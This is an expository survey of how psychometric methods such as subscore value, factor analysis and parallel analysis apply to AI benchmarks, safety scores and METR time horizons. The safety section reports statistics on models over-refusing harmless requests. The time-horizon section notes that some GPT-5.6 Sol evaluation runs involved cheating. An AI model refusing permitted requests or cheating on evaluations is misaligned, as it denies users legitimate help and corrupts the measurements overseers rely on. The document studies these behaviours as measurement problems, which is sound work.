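A test maker with fixed testing time also has to decide how many abilities to measure. In *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described this as a trade-off between *bandwidth*, the range of things a test covers, and *fidelity*, how accurately it measures each one. Which matters more depends on how the results will be used. A broad but imprecise test can be a good first screen if someone will follow up the results, but a decision that is hard to reverse calls for more precision.

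Psychologists measure this precision as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than error. If a 60-question test of one ability has a reliability of 0.90 and is split into four 15-question parts, each part should have a reliability of about 0.69.

*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) offers a way to decide whether the extra detail is worth the loss of precision. A person's *true subscore* is the average they would get over many equivalent versions of a subtest. A subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total does. The total can be the better predictor because it uses more questions, and answers about reading may carry information about mathematics.

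The measure of success is the share of squared prediction error that a score removes, compared with guessing the group average for everyone. For the subscore, this share is simply its reliability. For the total, it is

(correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total.

If a test has four equally long subtests, each with a reliability of 0.70, and every pair of true subscores has a correlation of 0.9, then the squared correlation in the formula is 0.925 and the total's reliability is 0.896. The total therefore removes 83% of the error, while the subscore removes only 70%. The table also shows results for weaker correlations and for using both scores together, an option Haberman also considered.

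| Correlation between true subscores | Error removed by the subscore | Error removed by the total | Error removed by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 53% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 68% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 83% | 84% |

The subscore is worth reporting if the correlation is below about 0.73. At a correlation of 0.9, the subscore would need a reliability of about 0.90 to match the total, so the test maker would have to lengthen a 15-question subtest to about 56 questions. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) divides the subscore's share by the total's to get a "value added ratio", which is above 1 when the subscore is the better predictor. In the table, the ratio falls from 1.31 to 0.84. Sinharay (2019) adds statistical tests for whether such a difference could be due to chance.

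Many published subscores would probably fail this comparison. *Module 32 Subscores I A Statistical Overview* (2025) found that several subscores in use were of inadequate quality. Its example is a test for prospective primary school teachers that covers four areas, including reading and mathematics.

Haberman's test is about individual scores, however, so it could give the wrong advice about trends. With a correlation of 0.9, a teacher should ignore a pupil's mathematics subscore and use the total. But if a whole generation improved in mathematics alone, the total would spread that gain over all four subjects, while the average mathematics subscore would show where it came from. Averaging over thousands of pupils also greatly reduces noise, so a subscore too unreliable to report for one child may be the right score for tracking a population.

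### Why AI models are a different case

These methods depend on having a population. An IQ of 110 has a clear meaning because the test makers know how a representative sample performed. The "average" AI model is the average of whichever models an analyst has listed, and those are not a random sample of any population. Developers choose which models to build and release, train many on overlapping data, and often make one model by modifying another. They can also train a model for a particular benchmark.

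Adding models to the list can change the result of Haberman's test even if the questions and the original models stay the same. In the first row of the table, the subscore removes 70% of the error and the total removes 53%. Suppose the analyst adds older models that are worse at everything, which triples the variance of each true subscore and raises the correlation between them from 0.5 to 0.83. The subscore then removes 88% of the error and the total removes 84%, so the four abilities look much more like one.

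An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model has improved at algebra can avoid part of this problem by reporting the share of algebra questions each model gets right, which doesn't depend on the other models in the list. Measurement invariance still matters, because a model that has seen the questions in training can score higher without being better at algebra. Psychologists can look for this kind of bias by comparing large samples of equally able people, but an evaluator with a single new model needs another method, such as writing new questions.

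## One general ability or several: factor analysis of AI leaderboards

Researchers have applied psychologists' methods to AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a subtest. They want to know whether the scores reflect one general ability or several, the question that divided Spearman and Thurstone. If one ability accounts for nearly all the differences between models' scores, a leaderboard needs only one number per model, and adding a benchmark of office work to a science exam provides little new information.

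The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. *Factor analysis* looks for a few unobserved factors that would reproduce these correlations. With k factors, the earlier equation for a subtest score becomes

z_j = λ_j1 f_1 + … + λ_jk f_k + e_j,

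where f_1 to f_k are the AI model's levels on the factors, the λs are the benchmark's loadings on them, and e_j is again everything else. The variance that the factors account for is the *common variance*. Principal component analysis, a simpler relative, finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance, without separating common variance from the rest. Studies of AI use both methods, so a "first factor" in one and a "first component" in another are percentages of different things.

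### How many factors to keep

Each principal component has an *eigenvalue*, the amount of variance it captures, in units where each benchmark contributes 1. The eigenvalues for 12 benchmarks therefore add up to 12, and a component with an eigenvalue of 6 captures half of the variance. Under Kaiser's rule, the analyst keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because it captures more variance than a single benchmark contributes. But in a small table, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even if the benchmarks are unrelated. To allow for this, the analyst can use *parallel analysis*, which means generating many random tables of the same size and keeping a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the random ones at the same rank. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, calculated that for 96 models and 12 benchmarks, the first eigenvalue has to exceed 1.79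 and the second 1.57.

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose four of the 12 benchmarks measure one ability and eight measure another. Benchmarks of the same ability correlate at 0.85, and the two abilities correlate at 0.75, so benchmarks of different abilities correlate at 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64. The first two eigenvalues are 9.24 and 1.26, and the other ten are each 0.15.

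Kaiser's rule correctly gives two factors here, even though the first component accounts for 77% of the variance. Parallel analysis with 96 models gives only one, because the second eigenvalue, 1.26, is below the chance threshold of 1.57. With several thousand models, chance would rarely raise the second eigenvalue much above 1.1, so parallel analysis would also give two. The number of factors can therefore depend on how many models the analyst has, even if the structure of their abilities is the same.

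Published factor counts vary just as widely. Zhu notes that one earlier study found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, while another, using Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold, found eight in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid or practical work measure anything that academic tests don't. The data came from the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers under the same conditions. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard listed 548 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning or effort setting). Zhu kept 421 of them, along with 12 benchmarks that had enough scores. Four of the benchmarks were "economic": GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (use of software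 tools). Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results are based on those 96.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance. File records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard, but deposited it publicly only later.

Parallel analysis found one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79.4% of the total variance, and the second was 0.91. The first component's share was nearly as high in the invented example with two abilities, so a share near 80% doesn't by itself rule out a second ability. The low second eigenvalue is better evidence against a second ability, at least one as distinct as in that example.

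Zhu reports that the first factor carries 74.5% of the common variance. The factor was dominant in every version of the analysis, but 74.5% isn't a precise measure of its dominance, because the figure depends on the number of factors and on how the software orients them. Zhu used a three-factor model, though none of the retention rules selected three factors, because the share in a one-factor model is 100% by definition. The first eigenvalue implies that the direction with the most common variance holds about 90% of it, so the reported first factor must point in a somewhat different direction. The share rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept one configuration of each AI model, and to 94.5% in an analysis of ranks.

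Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the linear effect of date from each benchmark and repeated the analysis, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 percentage points just missed the planned threshold of 15, but its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are also consistent with no fall. With one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points. Adjusting for date also removes real progress, since later models have better training and more data. The analysis therefore shows how much of the ranking is associated with release date, but not how much of it doesn't reflect real differences in ability. Zhu recommends that buyers compare models released at about the same time.

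After the adjustment, parallel analysis still found one factor, so the economic benchmarks formed no factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, at 0.50 to 1.01. But other benchmarks loaded on it too. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, loaded at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks did. Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, loaded at 0.82.

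### A better prediction without a separate factor

Zhu then tested prediction. For each economic benchmark in turn, Zhu hid its scores and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks, fitting the method on four-fifths of the models and testing it on the rest. One version used a single index, the average of the 11 scores, and the other used three factors. The comparison is

ΔMSE = MSE(single index) − MSE(three factors),

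where MSE is the mean squared error, so a positive value favours the three factors. With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients, ΔMSE was 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The single index already explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%.

The result depends on the prediction method. Another linear method gave almost the same gain, but random forests and gradient boosting, which predict through series of yes-or-no splits, gave changes of −0.23 and −0.18. With only 96 models, these tree methods did much worse with three inputs than with one. They were also less accurate than ridge regression with the single index, so the linear result deserves more weight. Still, the few extra dimensions helped only the simpler, linear methods.

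The two tests can disagree because parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it accounts for a lot of shared variance, while a small but consistent improvement is enough to pass the prediction test. Zhu concludes that researchers should run both and report which one a benchmark has passed.

But the prediction test doesn't show that economic work is a separate ability. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, by an average of 0.048. Also, when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. A better test would hide all four at once. The evidence supports reporting the benchmarks separately, since one index loses some information about most of them, but it doesn't support treating the economic ones differently from the rest.

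### Adjusting for the size of the model

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed a much larger table, with 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Parallel analysis found five factors, compared with Zhu's one. The two studies used different questions, so we can't attribute the difference entirely to the number of models, but a larger sample makes smaller factors easier to detect.

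Kearns suspected that the dominant factor mostly reflected model size. Larger models tend to do better at everything, which makes all the scores rise and fall together. When Kearns removed the relationship between size and each score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the correlation but not most of it. Parallel analysis then suggested six factors instead of five.

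Kearns goes further and calls the general factor "illusory". In a standard factor model, the first factor carried 72% of the common variance. In the thesis's "structured capabilities" model, which includes model size, the largest factor carried 41% and the next 36%. But this model also applied a logit transform, which stretches the scale near the minimum and maximum scores. When Kearns applied the transform without including size, the two largest factors carried 41% and 37%, almost the same split. The transform therefore explains the loss of the dominant factor better than model size does. Zhu originally attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to adjusting for size and based the 15-point threshold on it, a mistake the paper acknowledges.

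The smaller shares don't rule out a general ability either. Scores on all three large factors in Kearns's model rose with the size of the AI model, and several correlated factors can share one general factor above them, as Thurstone's abilities could. Kearns's model also predicted unseen tasks with less error on average than a method based on principal components (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

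### Single questions instead of benchmark totals

Each column in these tables is an average of many questions, so the analysis can't show whether those questions measure the same ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It repeatedly sampled questions from six benchmarks and compared six possible structures.

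The table gives the RMSEA and AUC for each structure. RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. AUC, calculated on answers held out of the fit, is the chance that the structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
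|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark abilities under a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A structure with unrelated abilities predicts held-out answers well but can't explain why benchmarks correlate. The most flexible structure, in the last row, reproduces the correlations best but predicts held-out answers poorly, which suggests that it fits noise. Hardy and colleagues preferred a structure with one general ability plus an unrelated ability for each benchmark, which does well on both measures.

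Grouping questions by benchmark explains only part of the variation in scores that remains after removing the general ability. When the researchers shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well. Some pairs of questions also stayed correlated under every structure, which could reflect shared formats or shared quirks of the models. A factor named after a benchmark may therefore include things the benchmark's designers did not mean to measure.

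The split separated the effects of model size from those of training. The general ability rose reliably with the number of parameters, but most of the benchmark-specific abilities hardly changed, except the one for MMLU-Pro. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with a much higher ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark and a lower one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Averaging the two would hide this trade-off, although the MuSR estimate was less reliable.

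Rankings near the top also depended on what the score included. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability, after allowing for differences between the people and groups that submitted them. About 90% of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A ranking can therefore be fairly stable overall and still be a poor way to choose the single best model. This doesn't prove that the new ranking is more accurate, because instruction following is useful even if it isn't general.

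### A first component that shrinks over time

A general factor could weaken from one generation of models to the next if developers specialise. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this has begun. Krakauer divided models into periods and ran a principal component analysis for each period on scores from MMLU, two mathematics benchmarks and a programming benchmark.

| Period | Models | Variance captured by the first component |
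|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64%, but the first figure comes from eight models and the second from only four. Even if the scores were random and unrelated, four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of a little over 60% on average. We therefore can't tell from the 64% whether a general factor survived, weakened or vanished. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for the last period and treats the apparent second factor in that period as a description of those four models.

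A comparison that includes a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, is somewhat better. The first component captured 92% of the variance in the second period and 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Seven models are still very few, and the drop has another possible explanation. As models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, their results bunch together and small errors determine their order. This lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

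When Krakauer instead added models one by one without removing the old ones, the first component on the original four benchmarks stayed above 90% of the variance. Early models scored low on all the benchmarks and later ones scored high, which inflates the correlations. The time window is therefore another choice of grain, and it determines whether the general factor looks stable or seems to decline. Parallel analysis found exactly one component in all seven groups of models large enough to test, so the evidence for a dominant general factor is stronger than the evidence for its decline.

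### Safety scores that pull in opposite directions

Capability benchmarks nearly all correlate positively, but Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that this wasn't true of eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark from its answers to individual questions, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

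The three factors were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of requests whose harmfulness depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated. Here too, the number of factors depended on the rule for choosing it, since one version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the three-factor version but consider it firmly established only that there are at least two.

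A model that refuses more harmful requests also tends to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests. If a developer averaged these three scores, an unusable model that refuses everything would get 67% (from 100%, 100% and 0%) and beat a model that responds correctly 60% of the time on all three.

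Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score makes the three benchmarks correlate positively, but the total then measures strictness, and a high score is no longer clearly good. Factor analysis can reveal the trade-off between blocking harmful answers and avoiding unnecessary refusals, but a combined safety score also requires a judgement about how many unnecessary refusals are acceptable for each harmful answer blocked.

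### Do tests with the same label measure the same thing?

Factor analysis looks for groups of benchmarks in the scores, while another approach starts by grouping benchmarks according to what their designers say they measure. A set of tests has *convergent validity* if tests of the same ability correlate strongly, and *discriminant validity* if tests of different abilities correlate less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both ideas in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a common label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis because most models scored alike on them or because answer formatting had distorted the results.

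Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked models similarly. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, so the rankings gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. Labels on safety benchmarks were often unreliable. Many pairs that shared the label "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" had correlations near or below zero.

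The format of a test sometimes mattered more than its subject. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label. When Desai and colleagues classified formats only by whether a language model did the grading, a shared label no longer predicted more similar rankings. A factor analysis of such benchmarks could easily find a "refusal factor" that partly reflects how the grader scores answers.

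BBQ is labelled a bias benchmark, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Its average correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ asks questions such as who is strong, after a passage that mentions only that a man and a woman go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both count as the same mistake in the accuracy score. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

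The finding on reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret because Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general factor. If larger or newer models are better at both, the two will correlate even if they are separate abilities. Hardy and colleagues did remove the general factor, and found that model size still gave an extra benefit on the knowledge-heavy MMLU-Pro but almost none on two reasoning benchmarks. This is some evidence that reasoning and knowledge can vary separately, although each benchmark also measures other things.

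### What a dominant first factor allows one to conclude

The most familiar single score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a version that combined 39 benchmarks. A single number for each model reproduced its scores on the individual benchmarks well. In a principal component analysis, the first component explained about half of the variance, with a positive weight on every benchmark listed.

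Parallel analysis gave only borderline support for a second component. Models that scored high on it tended to do well on tasks that require operating software and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores using similar models, which may have made the table look more orderly than it was.

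The analysis raises the question of whether the general dimension is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and raising it improves them all. If it is contingent, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. For example, suppose ten abilities have nothing in common except that developers improve all of them every year. If release date explains 80% of the variation in each, every pair has a correlation of 0.8, and the first component captures 82% of the variance.

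If age alone explained the correlations between models' benchmark scores, removing its effect would reduce them to zero. Among the 19 models that Krakauer analysed on five benchmarks, the average correlation only fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Models of the same age therefore still differ in some general way. This could reflect a single general ability, or it could be because some developers have more money to spend on every ability at once, and correlations between finished models can't show which.

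Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for a contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests testing models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data and checking whether the general dimension predicts their scores. For a more direct test, developers could train copies of one model on different subjects and measure how much each copy improves at the subjects it wasn't trained on.

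A dominant first factor justifies using one number to sort models into broad tiers and to make a first guess about a new benchmark similar to those in the index. It doesn't justify assuming that further training in one subject will improve another, or that a model's score on an unfamiliar kind of task will match its rank. It also can't show whether even the best model is good enough at a particular task to be useful or dangerous, because correlations stay the same if every model's score on one benchmark falls by 30 points.

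## The pace of AI progress: one trend or one for each domain

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time to measure how far models have come and how fast they are improving. Correlations between benchmarks can't show either. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time human professionals need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It isn't the time the model spends on the task, which is usually several times shorter.

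For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how strongly success depends on length. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's own tasks β averages about 0.6, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only 24 minutes.

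The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average over tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also needs a rule for what counts as one task. It treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work. The parts of a long task have to depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. Completing such a task roughly means getting every one of many steps right, which would explain why longer tasks are harder for models.

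### The same method in other domains

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. But all their tasks came from software engineering and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine benchmarks, using scores that others had published.

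In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more that doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a desktop from screenshots, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

Time horizons can differ between domains much more than their growth rates do, because a constant difference in difficulty changes only the length of the horizon. Suppose every computer-use task is as hard for a model as a software task that takes people 50 times as long. The model's computer-use horizon will then always be a fiftieth of its software horizon, and both will double at the same pace. If they double every four months, computer use will lag software by about 23 months, which is close to METR's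 estimate of about two years.

A single weak subskill could produce such a handicap. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures on its desktop tasks and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Inaccurate clicking probably isn't the whole explanation, because horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure as text.

Errors in the human times work the same way. If the contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be correct. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a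 factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

"Similar growth" is a looser description than it sounds, though, because differences in growth compound.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
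| 6 months | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 20 months | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |

If two domains started at the same level and one doubled every two months and the other every six, they would be 256-fold apart after two years. That gap is larger than the one between software and computer use. The domain therefore mattered more for the level in 2025, but growth rates could matter more in a forecast for 2030.

The growth rates are also rough. For one mathematics benchmark, Kwa estimated the human times by timing himself on 28 questions. Some benchmarks had only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both h and β, so METR assumed that β was 0.6. If all the tasks have the same length, a rise in the score from 50% to 80% represents 1.39/β doublings of h, which is 2.3 if β is 0.6 but only 1.2 if β is 1.2. When METR tried this shortcut on a programming benchmark with a high β, it overstated the growth.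 OSWorld had only overall scores, so the finding that AI's ability to use computers is growing at a similar rate is one of the less certain results.

METR calculated the horizon differently for driving. It took the average distance between disengagements, when the driver takes over from the software, from drivers' records and converted that distance into time. If disengagements come at a constant rate, k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is exp(−t/k). This equals one half at t = k ln 2, which METR took as the horizon. The 20-month doubling time describes one company's product, and METR thinks the company's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead.

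### Where length is the wrong measure

METR gave no time horizon for video, because the length of a video hardly predicts how hard the questions are. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put the model's time horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. This wouldn't mean it could do 1,000 minutes of work, since a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it, and a person who can skip through the film may answer in much less than its running time.

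METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed to answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Price was a similarly poor measure of difficulty on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with what the client had paid.

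METR's rule was to exclude a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% (a β below 0.25). This is sensible, but it limits the common trend to domains where longer tasks are noticeably harder for models. These were also mostly domains in which AI is relatively good and answers are easy to check. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were almost entirely missing.

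### Longer horizons and wider error bars

In software, horizons have since grown beyond what METR's original tasks could measure well. In January 2026, METR (2026) went from 14 to 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

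The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap between automatically checked software tasks and research that requires judgement therefore appears even within AI research.

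AI models may be less capable at everyday work in AI companies than on benchmarks, and may also improve more slowly at it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for equally capable models. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. The comparison is indirect because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch AI's general index.

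Even two time horizons for similar work can be hard to compare. *WeirdML time horizons* covers machine-learning code written by models from June 2023 to February 2026, and a single exponential curve fits the results well. Its human reference is a median AI researcher working without AI help. METR timed professional contractors, who could use language models on some of the research tasks. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same model gets a shorter measured horizon.

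### A profile on 18 scales

A time horizon measures all difficulty by how long a task takes people, while ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) measures each kind of difficulty separately. To build it, Lexin Zhou and colleagues chose 18 scales, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, from research on human abilities. They collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had a language model rate each question's demands on every scale from 0 to 5. They checked a sample of the model's ratings against human ratings.

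Each level has a written description. On the scale for spatial and physical reasoning, level 0 is copying text between documents, level 3 is predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind, and level 5 is writing assembly instructions for a complex machine.

The *ADELE technical blog* describes using the ratings to check construct validity, by comparing the abilities a benchmark requires with those its designers meant to measure. Many benchmarks do poorly on this check because they require abilities outside their stated subject or leave out abilities the subject should include.

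The second use is to give each model an ability score on each scale. The analyst takes the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The score is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. This resembles the time horizon, except that each model gets 18 numbers instead of one.

The ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. These predictions are about as good as those from other methods, or better, and are much better on unfamiliar kinds of question. That is good evidence that the scales capture something real about difficulty, but not that each ability score is accurate. Suppose a question needs level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, and a model's abilities in them are 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because its natural science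 is too weak. ADeLe will count the failure against the model's formal science score, because that was the higher demand, and leave the question out of its natural science score.

The 18 scales fall into ten groups. Across 21 language models released over several years, the best scores rose in every group without a plateau, and the rise was roughly linear in all but attention and scanning. Model size mattered most for the knowledge scales, while models that reason at length gained most in logical reasoning, abstraction and understanding other minds. In the seven groups with comparable human data, models passed the level of a good 13- to 14-year-old student in 2023 or 2024.

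The Volume scale measures how long a competent person would need to answer a question. Above the lowest levels, each level represents ten times as much work as the one below, so a straight line on this scale means exponential growth in hours, which is what METR found. But the strongest models now score above level 5, and no question is above that level, so their scores are extrapolations. The models also worked only with text and without tools, and none were Claude models.

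It is harder to say which abilities rose fastest, because steps on different scales have no common unit. Going from level 3 to level 4 means moving from high-school to undergraduate knowledge on a subject scale, but it means ten times as much work on the Volume scale.

### Do capability scores have equal units?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability, including a single capability index, is guaranteed to have evenly spaced units. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30, but two ten-point rises on a benchmark may represent different improvements in ability. If they do, a bend in a graph of scores over time may come from the test rather than from a change in the pace of progress.

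The choice of tasks can create such a bend by itself. Suppose a model masters one more level of difficulty every year, and a 100-task test has ten tasks at each of levels 1 to 4 and 30 at each of levels 5 and 6. The model's score rises by 10 points a year for four years and then by 30 points a year for two, although the model still advances one level a year.

Lewis points out that human time gives odd results as a measure of ability, though it looks like a better unit because an hour is a fixed length. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so on this scale a minor update was a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, steady progress in ability would make the horizon grow exponentially.

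Doublings of an AI system's time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem to improve faster while its horizon was in that flat range.

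Lewis proposes a related explanation for the faster growth that began in 2024. METR's task set combines very short software actions with longer tasks. If success on the longer tasks depends more sharply on ability, the horizon will start rising faster when models reach them. A test with altered data supports the idea that a single curve fits the two groups poorly. When an analyst changed Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its estimated horizon fell by about 25%, because the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

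The main evidence for a single trend is that differently built measures agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined its general index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a mathematics index and an index from WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compared how well each predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, two straight lines described the results best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration.

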